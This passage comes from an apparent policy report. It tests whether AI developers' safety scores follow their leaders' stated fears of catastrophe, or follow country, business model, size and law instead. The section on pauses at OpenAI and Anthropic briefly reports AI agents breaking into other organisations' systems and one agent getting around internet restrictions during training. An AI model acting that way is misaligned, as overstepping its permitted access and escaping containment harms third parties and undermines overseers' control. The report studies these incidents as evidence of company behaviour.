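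Even so, xAI lost people who had publicly shared Musk's fears. Wu and Igor Babuschkin were the two xAI co-founders who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Wayt reports that every co-founder except Musk has left.

eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* reports that Musk responded that the company was reorganising. He told staff that xAI would have four core areas, none of them safety: the Grok chatbot, coding, video and a project to build a software company run by AI agents. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) quotes him as saying, "What matters is velocity and acceleration."

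The Institute sent its survey in April, and xAI did not answer for the first time since the first edition. This may explain a good part of the fall in its score. The two domains that depend most on the survey are Information Sharing and, because of the questions on whistleblowing, Governance. Lower grades in those two domains reduced xAI's overall score by 0.17 to 0.43 points, out of a total drop of 0.52. The rest must have come from other domains, including Risk Assessment, where reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing.

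Safety staffing at xAI was low from the start. The image scandal, the merger and the departures came next, followed by the unanswered survey and the lower grade. Competition is the best explanation, because Musk told staff that the fastest company would be the leader. The merger complicates the comparison because it changed xAI's ownership, but Musk was in charge before and after it.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

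OpenAI and Anthropic made some of their most expensive safety decisions of 2026 after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The break-ins became public in July.

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until late that month. In September, an agent got around internet restrictions during training. OpenAI responded by pausing more work on its most capable models, then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

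Growing fear by Sam Altman does not explain this sequence well. He had been sounding calmer, yet OpenAI gave up more for safety in the summer of 2026 than it was known to have given up in the years when he made his gloomiest statements. Each pause followed an incident within weeks.

Commercial and legal motives also favor these decisions. Few businesses would buy an agent that might attack a stranger's servers, and a company whose agents keep doing so can expect lawsuits and investigations. A chief executive who had never worried about extinction might therefore have made the same decisions.

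Events at Anthropic followed a similar order, although Dario Amodei has remained much more alarmed than Altman. The company paused for several weeks some of its riskier training environments, the simulated settings where models learn by trial and error. It also reassigned 150 engineers. If they all moved to safety or security work, they outnumber the 119 people Glass.ai had counted in safety roles at Anthropic in March. At the $500,000 a person assumed earlier, they would cost $75 million a year, nearly four times the company's $20 million donation to supporters of regulation. If they returned to their old jobs after three months, the cost would be about $19 million.

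Anthropic's record earlier in the year also counts against belief as the main explanation. Amodei's warnings became sharper while the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and the Institute wrote that conviction and commitment had "begun to move in opposite directions". Anthropic still paused some of its training within six months of dropping the promise. An outsider could not have predicted the timing of that pause from Amodei's warnings or the company's written policy, but might have predicted it from news of the break-ins.

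Belief could still affect how strongly a company reacts to an incident. After the Grok scandal, xAI only restricted image generation, while OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted model training after their own incidents. However, Musk's stated worry is at least as great as Altman's, so stated belief doesn't predict this difference either. The incidents also differed in kind, because sexualised images are a failure of product rules that filters can fix, while agents that break out of a test raise doubts about the training itself.

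Competition may have made these pauses easier. OpenAI and Anthropic had trouble in the same month and both held back some of their work that summer, so neither had to pause while the other carried on as normal. Meta was under more competitive pressure with Muse, because Instinct was winning users while Meta waited. Yet Meta delayed its agent for months, far longer than OpenAI's first training pause, even though Zuckerberg plays down catastrophic risk and Altman has warned of it.

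A costly pause would be better evidence of belief if no incident had preceded it. Anthropic disclosed a delayed training run around the time of its share sale, which might qualify. But it filed its prospectus in October, three months after the break-ins became public, so the delay may have been another response to them.

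## Belief compared with business model, size and jurisdiction

Several developers changed their safety practices in 2026 although their chief executives' stated views on catastrophic risk stayed much the same. Belief could still explain differences between companies, because companies make some of the decisions that shape safety spending only once, often in their first year.

### How belief could reach a budget

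Founders decide what a company is for before it has customers or outside shareholders who might object. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021 with safety as a stated purpose, so later investors knew some of their money would pay for research with no obvious product. Founders can also write that purpose into the company's legal structure. Anthropic's trust, which elects most of the board, might protect a safety budget even if Amodei changed his mind. The trust helps Anthropic's grade directly, because company structure is one of the four indicators in the AI Safety Index's Governance domain.

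Hiring could spread a leader's beliefs through the company. Gupta, Briscoe and Hambrick (2017), in *Red, blue, and purple firms*, used employees' political donations to measure the beliefs of Fortune 500 workforces. Companies with more liberal employees made greater advances in corporate social responsibility, and the link was stronger at companies that relied heavily on skilled staff. Hambrick told Penn State that a donor's employer predicts which party gets the money much better than the donor's state does. AI developers compete for a small number of researchers, so a founder's reputation for caution or speed may affect who applies.

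Voting control determines whether a leader can act on a belief when others disagree. Anthropic's founders, Zuckerberg and Musk have a great deal of control, while Hassabis answers to Alphabet. If control were the deciding factor, Musk's fears should have affected xAI more than Hassabis's have affected Google DeepMind. Judging by the grades, they seem to have had less effect.

Causation could also run from safety investment to belief. A company that tests its models thoroughly will find more alarming behaviour, and its chief executive will hear about it. Safety researchers may also persuade the people they work for. Hudson (2025), in *Selection or Socialization*, followed 823 US companies over 21 years and found that top managers' politics changed on the job, apparently more through the influence of colleagues than through formal power. If the same happens with beliefs about AI, a large safety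 team could be why a leader is worried.

In most industries, a board that wants a more responsible company can appoint a chief executive who agrees. This kind of reverse causation is less likely here because most of the nine leaders founded or co-founded their companies, so no board chose them for their views.

### Research on chief executives' values

Management researchers have studied a similar question in ordinary companies for decades. In 1984 Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason proposed that a company partly reflects its top managers. Much of the later work tests this idea on corporate social responsibility, meaning voluntary policies that go beyond the law and benefit people other than the owners. Safety investment mostly fits this definition, although preventing a disaster also protects the developer.

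Chin, Hambrick and Treviño's *Political Ideologies of CEOs* (2013) studied 249 chief executives. It measured their politics by their donations in the ten years before they got the job, so the job can't have caused their views. Liberal chief executives advanced social responsibility more than conservative ones, and the difference was larger when the chief executive had more power.

The study also found that when profits fell, liberal chief executives kept up their programmes while conservative ones cut them. The researchers call the conservatives "fair weather supporters" in an excerpt published in *Left, Right and CSR* (Business and Management INK, 2013). This suggests studying what AI leaders do when safety becomes expensive.

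Anthropic's record is mixed by that standard. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract as a result. But when competition increased, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development. The lost contract is evidence that the company will give up revenue on principle, though the principle wasn't about losing control of AI.

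*Are Red or Blue Companies More Likely to go Green?* (Di Giuli and Kostovetsky, 2011) gives a clearer idea of how large such effects are. It covers the 3,000 largest listed US companies from 2003 to 2009, using ratings that add a point for each good practice and subtract one for each bad one. Companies whose chief executive had donated only to Democrats scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than those whose chief executive had donated only to Republicans, after adjusting for industry, home state and other characteristics.

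Companies also scored 0.11 standard deviations higher for every additional ten percentage points in the Democratic share of their home state's presidential vote. Companies in strongly Democratic and strongly Republican states could therefore differ in score by more than their chief executives' politics would predict.

Di Giuli and Kostovetsky also checked for reverse causation and found little evidence that responsible companies were more likely to hire Democrats from outside. They also used the politics of the state where the founder went to college, which a company's later behaviour can't have changed, and politics still predicted responsibility. The extra responsibility cost Democratic-leaning companies about $20 million a year, or roughly 10% of net income.

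The nine AI Safety Index scores from July 2026 have a standard deviation of about 0.85, so an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be about 0.13 points on the index. The gap between developers with concerned leaders and those with dismissive ones is 0.87 points, nearly seven times as large. Either beliefs about catastrophe matter far more at AI developers than politics does at ordinary companies, or something else accounts for most of the gap.

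A leader's beliefs could have an unusually large effect on safety investment, because a founder who thinks his product could kill everyone has a stronger motive to act than one who merely votes for environmental protection. But an effect of typical size would be much too small to see in an index where low scorers can move by half a point for no obvious reason.

Other estimates of the effect of values are also small. Li, Tosun and Eshraghi built an index of chief executives' values from their observable behaviour and background. Among S&P 500 companies, a one-standard-deviation rise in this index was associated with an environmental, social and governance score about 2% higher. Some studies have found no link between a chief executive's politics and their company's social responsibility.

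Who the chief executive is seems to matter much more than any single belief that person holds. Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022), in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?*, analysed 1,199 chief executives at 819 US companies. They compared each one's record with the company's condition before the appointment, and attributed about 30% of the variation in social responsibility to the chief executive. The company's earlier condition explained 34%, its industry 4% and the calendar year 4%.

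The 30% estimate depends on the method, and other standard techniques gave 7% to 22%. The lowest figure came from tracking 48 executives who had led at least two companies, and it counted only the behaviour they took from one to the next. But the estimate was still 27% when Wernicke and colleagues looked only at appointments that followed a death, an illness or an ordinary retirement. In those cases, the board probably wasn't changing chief executives in order to change direction.

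That share covers everything about a person, including charisma, greed and narcissism, which other studies have linked to social responsibility. Amodei and Musk both believe AI could be catastrophic, but they differ in many other ways that affect how they run a company. Leaders could therefore have a large effect even if this belief has a small one.

A chief executive's power doesn't reliably increase safety investment either, because voting control lets a leader protect a safety budget or cut it. *CEO power and corporate social responsibility* (2019) covered 1,574 US companies and found that those with more powerful chief executives did less for social responsibility. This is consistent with the finding that power strengthens the effect of liberal views, if most of the powerful executives would rather spend the money on something else.

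Wernicke and colleagues found that chief executives mattered somewhat more in industries that gave them more freedom, explaining 33% of the variation there and 27% in industries that gave them less. They expect leaders to matter less in countries where companies act responsibly mainly to comply with government policy. If that applies to AI, Zhang Peng's beliefs should affect Z.ai less than Amodei's beliefs affect Anthropic.

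### Ranking the nine by belief and by country

The July 2026 scores rank the nine developers from Anthropic (1st) to Mistral (9th). We can calculate how often a randomly chosen group of companies would rank as high as those with concerned leaders.

Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk have warned of catastrophe most prominently. Their companies rank 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 7th, and these ranks add up to 13. There are 126 ways to choose four companies out of nine, and seven of them give a total of 13 or less:

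- 1, 2, 3, 4 (total 10)
- 1, 2, 3, 5 (total 11)
- 1, 2, 3, 6 and 1, 2, 4, 5 (total 12)
- 1, 2, 3, 7; 1, 2, 4, 6; and 1, 3, 4, 5 (total 13)

A result at least this favourable would happen by chance 7 times in 126, or 5.6% of the time. This report also classes Zhang of Z.ai as concerned. Including Z.ai gives the concerned group ranks 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7. Seven of the 126 possible groups of five rank at least as well, so the probability is still 5.6%.

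Country predicts the ranking slightly better. The five developers with American owners, including Google DeepMind, rank 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 7th. Of the 126 possible groups of five, only four (3.2%), including this one, rank at least as high overall.

The table shows the same calculation for other ways of coding the leaders and for other characteristics. When a developer is left out, the rest are renumbered.

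| Group | Ranks | Groups that do at least as well | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five concerned leaders | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 | 7 of 126 | 5.6% |
| Same, without Zhang | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 7 of 126 | 5.6% |
| Same, with Musk recoded as not concerned | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 2 of 126 | 1.6% |
| Same, leaving xAI out | 1, 2, 3, 5 of 8 | 2 of 70 | 2.9% |
| Same, with Pichai as Google DeepMind's leader | 1, 2, 5, 7 | 18 of 126 | 14.3% |
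| Same, with Wang as Meta's leader | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 2 of 84 | 2.4% |
| Same, leaving out the two silent leaders | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 of 7 | 4 of 21 | 19.0% |
| American owner | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 4 of 126 | 3.2% |
| American owner, leaving xAI out | 1, 2, 3, 4 of 8 | 1 of 70 | 1.4% |
| Closed flagship model | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 4 of 84 | 4.8% |
| Part of a larger company | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 69 of 126 | 54.8% |
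| Sells mainly to organisations | 1, 5, 6, 9 | 80 of 126 | 63.5% |

The share attributed to belief ranges from 1.6% to 19%, depending on judgment calls. Recoding Musk strengthens the case for belief most, but the main reason to recode him is that xAI's conduct doesn't match his warnings. Inferring his beliefs from that conduct would assume the link between belief and conduct that is being tested. Leaving out xAI has a similar problem because it removes the clearest counterexample, and it also makes country look like an even better predictor.

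The result is also sensitive to tiny differences in score. Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01, and if they swapped places, the share for the five concerned leaders would rise from 5.6% to 9.5%.

Belief and country are hard to separate because they divide the nine developers in almost the same way. The only exceptions are Meta, an American company with a dismissive leader, and Z.ai, a Chinese company with a concerned one. Meta scored 0.44 higher than Z.ai, which is slight evidence that country predicts the score better than belief does.

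We can also separate belief from nationality by shuffling the belief labels within the American and non-American groups, but not between them. Of the 20 possible arrangements, four (20%) support the belief explanation at least as strongly as the real one does. Shuffling nationality only among companies whose leaders are in the same belief class gives three of 20 (15%) for the nationality explanation. Each explanation therefore has little support once the other is held fixed.

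The Future of Life Institute chose these nine companies mainly for their capability, not at random, so the percentages don't support a conclusion about AI developers in general. The companies also aren't independent of each other, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and the same seven reviewers graded all nine.

We also knew the scores before choosing what to test. If someone tests five unrelated explanations, each with a 5% chance of looking good by accident, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will. The table has more than five rows, though many overlap.

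### Legal duties

The obvious way for country to matter is through law. The main rules differ in what they require and when they began.

| Rules | In effect from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on generative AI | August 15, 2023 | Keep illegal content out; for public services that could influence opinion, pass a security assessment and register the algorithm |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with fines possible a year later | Document the model; for the most powerful models, also test them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents |
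| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework, file disclosures and report safety incidents |

China's rules came first, but they concern content and public order more than loss of control. Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated material. None of these rules requires a developer to publish a plan for catastrophic risks, so a Chinese company can comply with all of them and still get an F for its safety framework.

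California's law, SB 53, comes closest to what the AI Safety Index rewards. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). According to CalMatters' digest of the bill, large developers must write and implement a framework and publish it prominently on their websites. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* adds that the law was the first in any state aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

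These laws cannot have been the original cause of the American lead, because all five American developers had published frameworks by August 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53. They also took the top five of the seven places in the July 2025 Index. SB 53 may still matter now, because it makes it harder for a company to withdraw a framework it published voluntarily.

New York's law could have affected the July 2026 grades only if companies were already preparing for it, because it takes effect six months after the grades came out. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the final version cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger fine is about 0.03% of what Anthropic spent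 on computing and infrastructure in six months, so any deterrent has to come mostly from publicity and lawsuits.

These laws can apply to foreign companies. The EU's rules cover any developer that offers a model there, so Anthropic and OpenAI have the same basic duties as Mistral. This is one reason Mistral's last place is weak evidence of whether European law works. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a foreign developer isn't automatically exempt.

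Size matters more under the American laws. California and New York both place the heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, though New York originally defined this group by computing power. California's law, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also counts the revenue of companies under common control with the developer, so Alphabet's revenue puts Google DeepMind over the threshold. Mistral and DeepSeek probably fell below it in 2025.

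Alibaba's group revenue is far above $500 million, so it may have to publish a framework in 2027 if its models use enough computing power and operate in New York. If it publishes one, we'll have better evidence that the law can get a company to do so even when its leader isn't worried about catastrophic risk.

For now, law doesn't explain why American developers score higher, and it can't explain xAI's score at all. Other things American developers have in common may explain the gap. They have more chips and money, recruit from a community where researchers have discussed catastrophic risk for years, and publish in a language all the reviewers can read.

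### Business model

Selling mainly to organisations does not appear to predict a higher rank, although customers who pay for a model directly seem to have the best reasons to demand a safe one. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and ranks first, but Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral also sell mainly to organisations and rank 5th, 6th and 9th. The four companies' average rank is 5.25, slightly worse than the 5 we would expect by chance.

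Business customers may want different safeguards from different AI companies. A bank that uses Claude on Anthropic's servers depends on Anthropic's filters and monitoring. A bank that runs a Mistral model on its own computers may prefer to control filters and monitoring itself, and Mistral says it offers that control. This could make Mistral's customers careful while giving Mistral little reason to spend money on safeguards.

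Even at Anthropic, customer demand can explain only part of the safety spending. Customers have good reasons to care about leaked data and hijacked agents, but less reason to pay for research into whether a future model might deceive its developers, since they would benefit whichever company did it. Anthropic's long list of safety publications is therefore better evidence of its leaders' beliefs than its models' resistance to prompt injection.

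The commercial explanation fits advertising companies badly. Google and Meta, which get most of their revenue from advertising, rank 3rd and 4th. Google's large cloud business gives it some of Anthropic's incentives, but Meta had little business of that kind until recently. A company that depends on advertising may care about its reputation with regulators and the public, or it may have enough money to employ people who do.

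Cloud providers have a further reason to invest in safety, because one bad incident could drive away customers who also rent computers and storage from them. Alibaba Cloud is the only developer in the sample whose main business is cloud services. It scored 0.87, so this incentive doesn't seem to be enough by itself.

Whether a developer releases open weights predicts its score better than its leaders' beliefs do. The three developers that usually publish the weights of their flagship models, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, average 0.56, while the other six average 1.63. Some of that difference is automatic, because open weights rule out several safeguards. Releasing weights also brings in little money directly, so these developers have less to spend.

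However, no American company in the sample has an open flagship model, and grouping developers by open weights gives nearly the same two groups as grouping them by country. The only exception is Alibaba Cloud, which is Chinese but keeps its best models closed. Its score is close to Z.ai's, which suggests that being Chinese matters more than being open, but one company isn't enough evidence to conclude that.

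### Size and money

The size of the parent company does not predict rank. Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba Cloud and xAI belong to much larger businesses, and their average rank is 5, the same as the average for the other five companies. Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba could each fund the largest safety programme in the world without investors noticing the cost.

Revenue from AI does not explain Anthropic's lead. Anthropic and OpenAI have built large businesses around their models and hold the top two places, but Anthropic already ranked first in December 2024, when its annualised revenue was about $1 billion. OpenAI was earning several times as much and ranked third. Alphabet and Meta each had total revenue more than a hundred times Anthropic's, and Meta came last of six.

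Anthropic's grade hasn't changed much as the company has grown. In the first half of 2026, its bill for computing and infrastructure alone was several times its annualised revenue at the end of 2024, but its score, which rose from 2.13 to 2.64 by July 2025, has hardly moved since. The company's safety policies came before most of its money, so revenue can't have been their main cause.

Investors' money is harder to rule out as an explanation. Anthropic had raised billions by 2024, and a company with few chips to spare can't run a large interpretability team. A developer probably needs a minimum amount of capital to do well in the Index. Lack of money can't explain xAI's poor result. Mistral may be below the minimum, though a whistleblower policy and a written framework cost very little.

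### Model capability

Developers of stronger models have more to guard against, and the top three companies in the Index are also among the leaders in capability. DeepSeek, which had fallen outside the top ten on the leaderboard the Future of Life Institute used, came second to last in the Index. Capability could also make leaders' beliefs appear linked to safety investment, if people who run the most powerful systems see the most alarming things and talk about them.

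The order in which the first frameworks appeared is evidence that capability isn't the whole explanation. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, even though most people in the field regarded OpenAI's GPT-4 as the strongest model when Anthropic published. The two companies had similar information about where the technology was heading, so Anthropic's founders probably moved sooner because they were more worried or because they had chosen safety as the company's purpose.

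Capability also grew quickly in 2026, but the top three scores barely moved between December 2025 and July 2026. The Future of Life Institute called the first half of the year a turning point, in which models crossed thresholds that their own developers considered too serious for unrestricted release. Reviewers noted that no company had run human uplift trials on its flagship model under review. These trials are the most direct test of whether a model helps people do serious harm.

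Reviewers may have expected more of companies as the danger grew, which would hide some real improvement. The grading standards were meant to be absolute, but a panel that has just read about Mythos may apply them more strictly than before.

Capability seems to affect particular decisions. Both OpenAI and Anthropic put stronger safeguards on models they judged able to help with weapons, as their frameworks require. Capability is a weaker predictor of which companies will have such a framework or a team able to make that judgement. xAI's models were strong enough for the company to be included in the Index, but it still failed.

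### Three pairs of similar companies

Comparing similar companies avoids some of the overlap between explanations, though each pair still differs in more than one way.

xAI and Anthropic are both American. Both keep their flagship's weights private and have a founder who has warned of catastrophe. Yet Anthropic scored 2.01 points higher in July 2026, and its lead was at least 1.38 in every earlier edition. The July gap is far larger than the average difference of 1.15 between American and other developers. Country, open weights and stated belief can't explain a gap between two companies that have all three in common.

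A founder controls most of the remaining differences. Anthropic recruited people who wanted to work on safety and gave a trust power over its board, while Musk told xAI's staff that velocity and acceleration were what mattered. Anthropic also has more business customers. The comparison suggests that belief affects a company mainly when founders build an organisation around it early, which would explain why Musk's warnings have had so little visible effect.

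Google and Meta are the pair of companies that best supports the hypothesis. Both are rich American companies that earn most of their revenue from advertising, but their AI leaders have very different views on catastrophic risk. Google DeepMind has scored higher than Meta in all four editions, by between 0.69 and 0.98 points. Its lead was as wide in December 2024, when neither company faced a frontier-AI law in California or New York.

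The laboratories' histories may matter more than what their leaders say now. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, four years before Google bought it, and has led it ever since. LeCun, who considers fears of extinction misplaced, set up Meta's research laboratory in 2013. Each had years to hire people who shared his outlook. The safety gap has persisted since Meta's laboratory changed leaders, as we would expect for some time if belief affects safety through hiring.

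Meta's open models could also explain the gap between the two companies in the earlier editions, but Google DeepMind was still well ahead after Meta closed its flagship model in 2026. Google's cloud customers could explain the gap too. Anyone who considers Pichai the real leader will see this as comparing a leader who is silent about catastrophic risk with one who dismisses it. I would still give this pair more weight than any rank test, because both companies have the same country, wealth and main source of income.

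Mistral and DeepSeek are both much smaller than the American leaders, publish their weights and have models that lag behind the best. Mensch, who leads Mistral, dismisses catastrophic risk, while DeepSeek's Liang is silent on it, and the two companies are under different governments. DeepSeek scored 0.47 and Mistral 0.33, a gap well within the noise, so we can't detect an effect of either difference. Both scores are also close to the bottom of the scale, where there is little room for an effect to appear.

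Mistral has made more promises than DeepSeek, having signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU Code of Practice, but it has gained no visible advantage from doing so.

### Amazon, Microsoft and IBM

Companies outside the nine help because some of them have combinations of characteristics that don't occur in the sample. They have no AI Safety Index scores, so we can compare only their frameworks and disclosures.

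Amazon and Microsoft have published safety frameworks. Both companies are American, sell cloud services to businesses and signed the Seoul commitments. Neither Andy Jassy of Amazon nor Satya Nadella of Microsoft is known for warning that AI could kill everyone. Their frameworks therefore fit explanations based on country, customers or public promises better than one based on a leader's belief in catastrophic risk.

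IBM is also American and depends even more on large organisations as customers, but it isn't on METR's list of twelve companies with published frameworks. This may be because its models are much less powerful than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. IBM's case suggests that business customers can make a company open about its products without leading it to publish plans for a catastrophe.

Its score of 95 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index supports this reading. Seven companies, including IBM, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted their own transparency reports, but Stanford CRFM, which runs the index, had to prepare the reports for Anthropic, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba (Stanford CRFM, 2025). On this measure, Anthropic was less cooperative than Meta, even though Amodei is the most outspoken leader in the sample and Zuckerberg plays down the risk.
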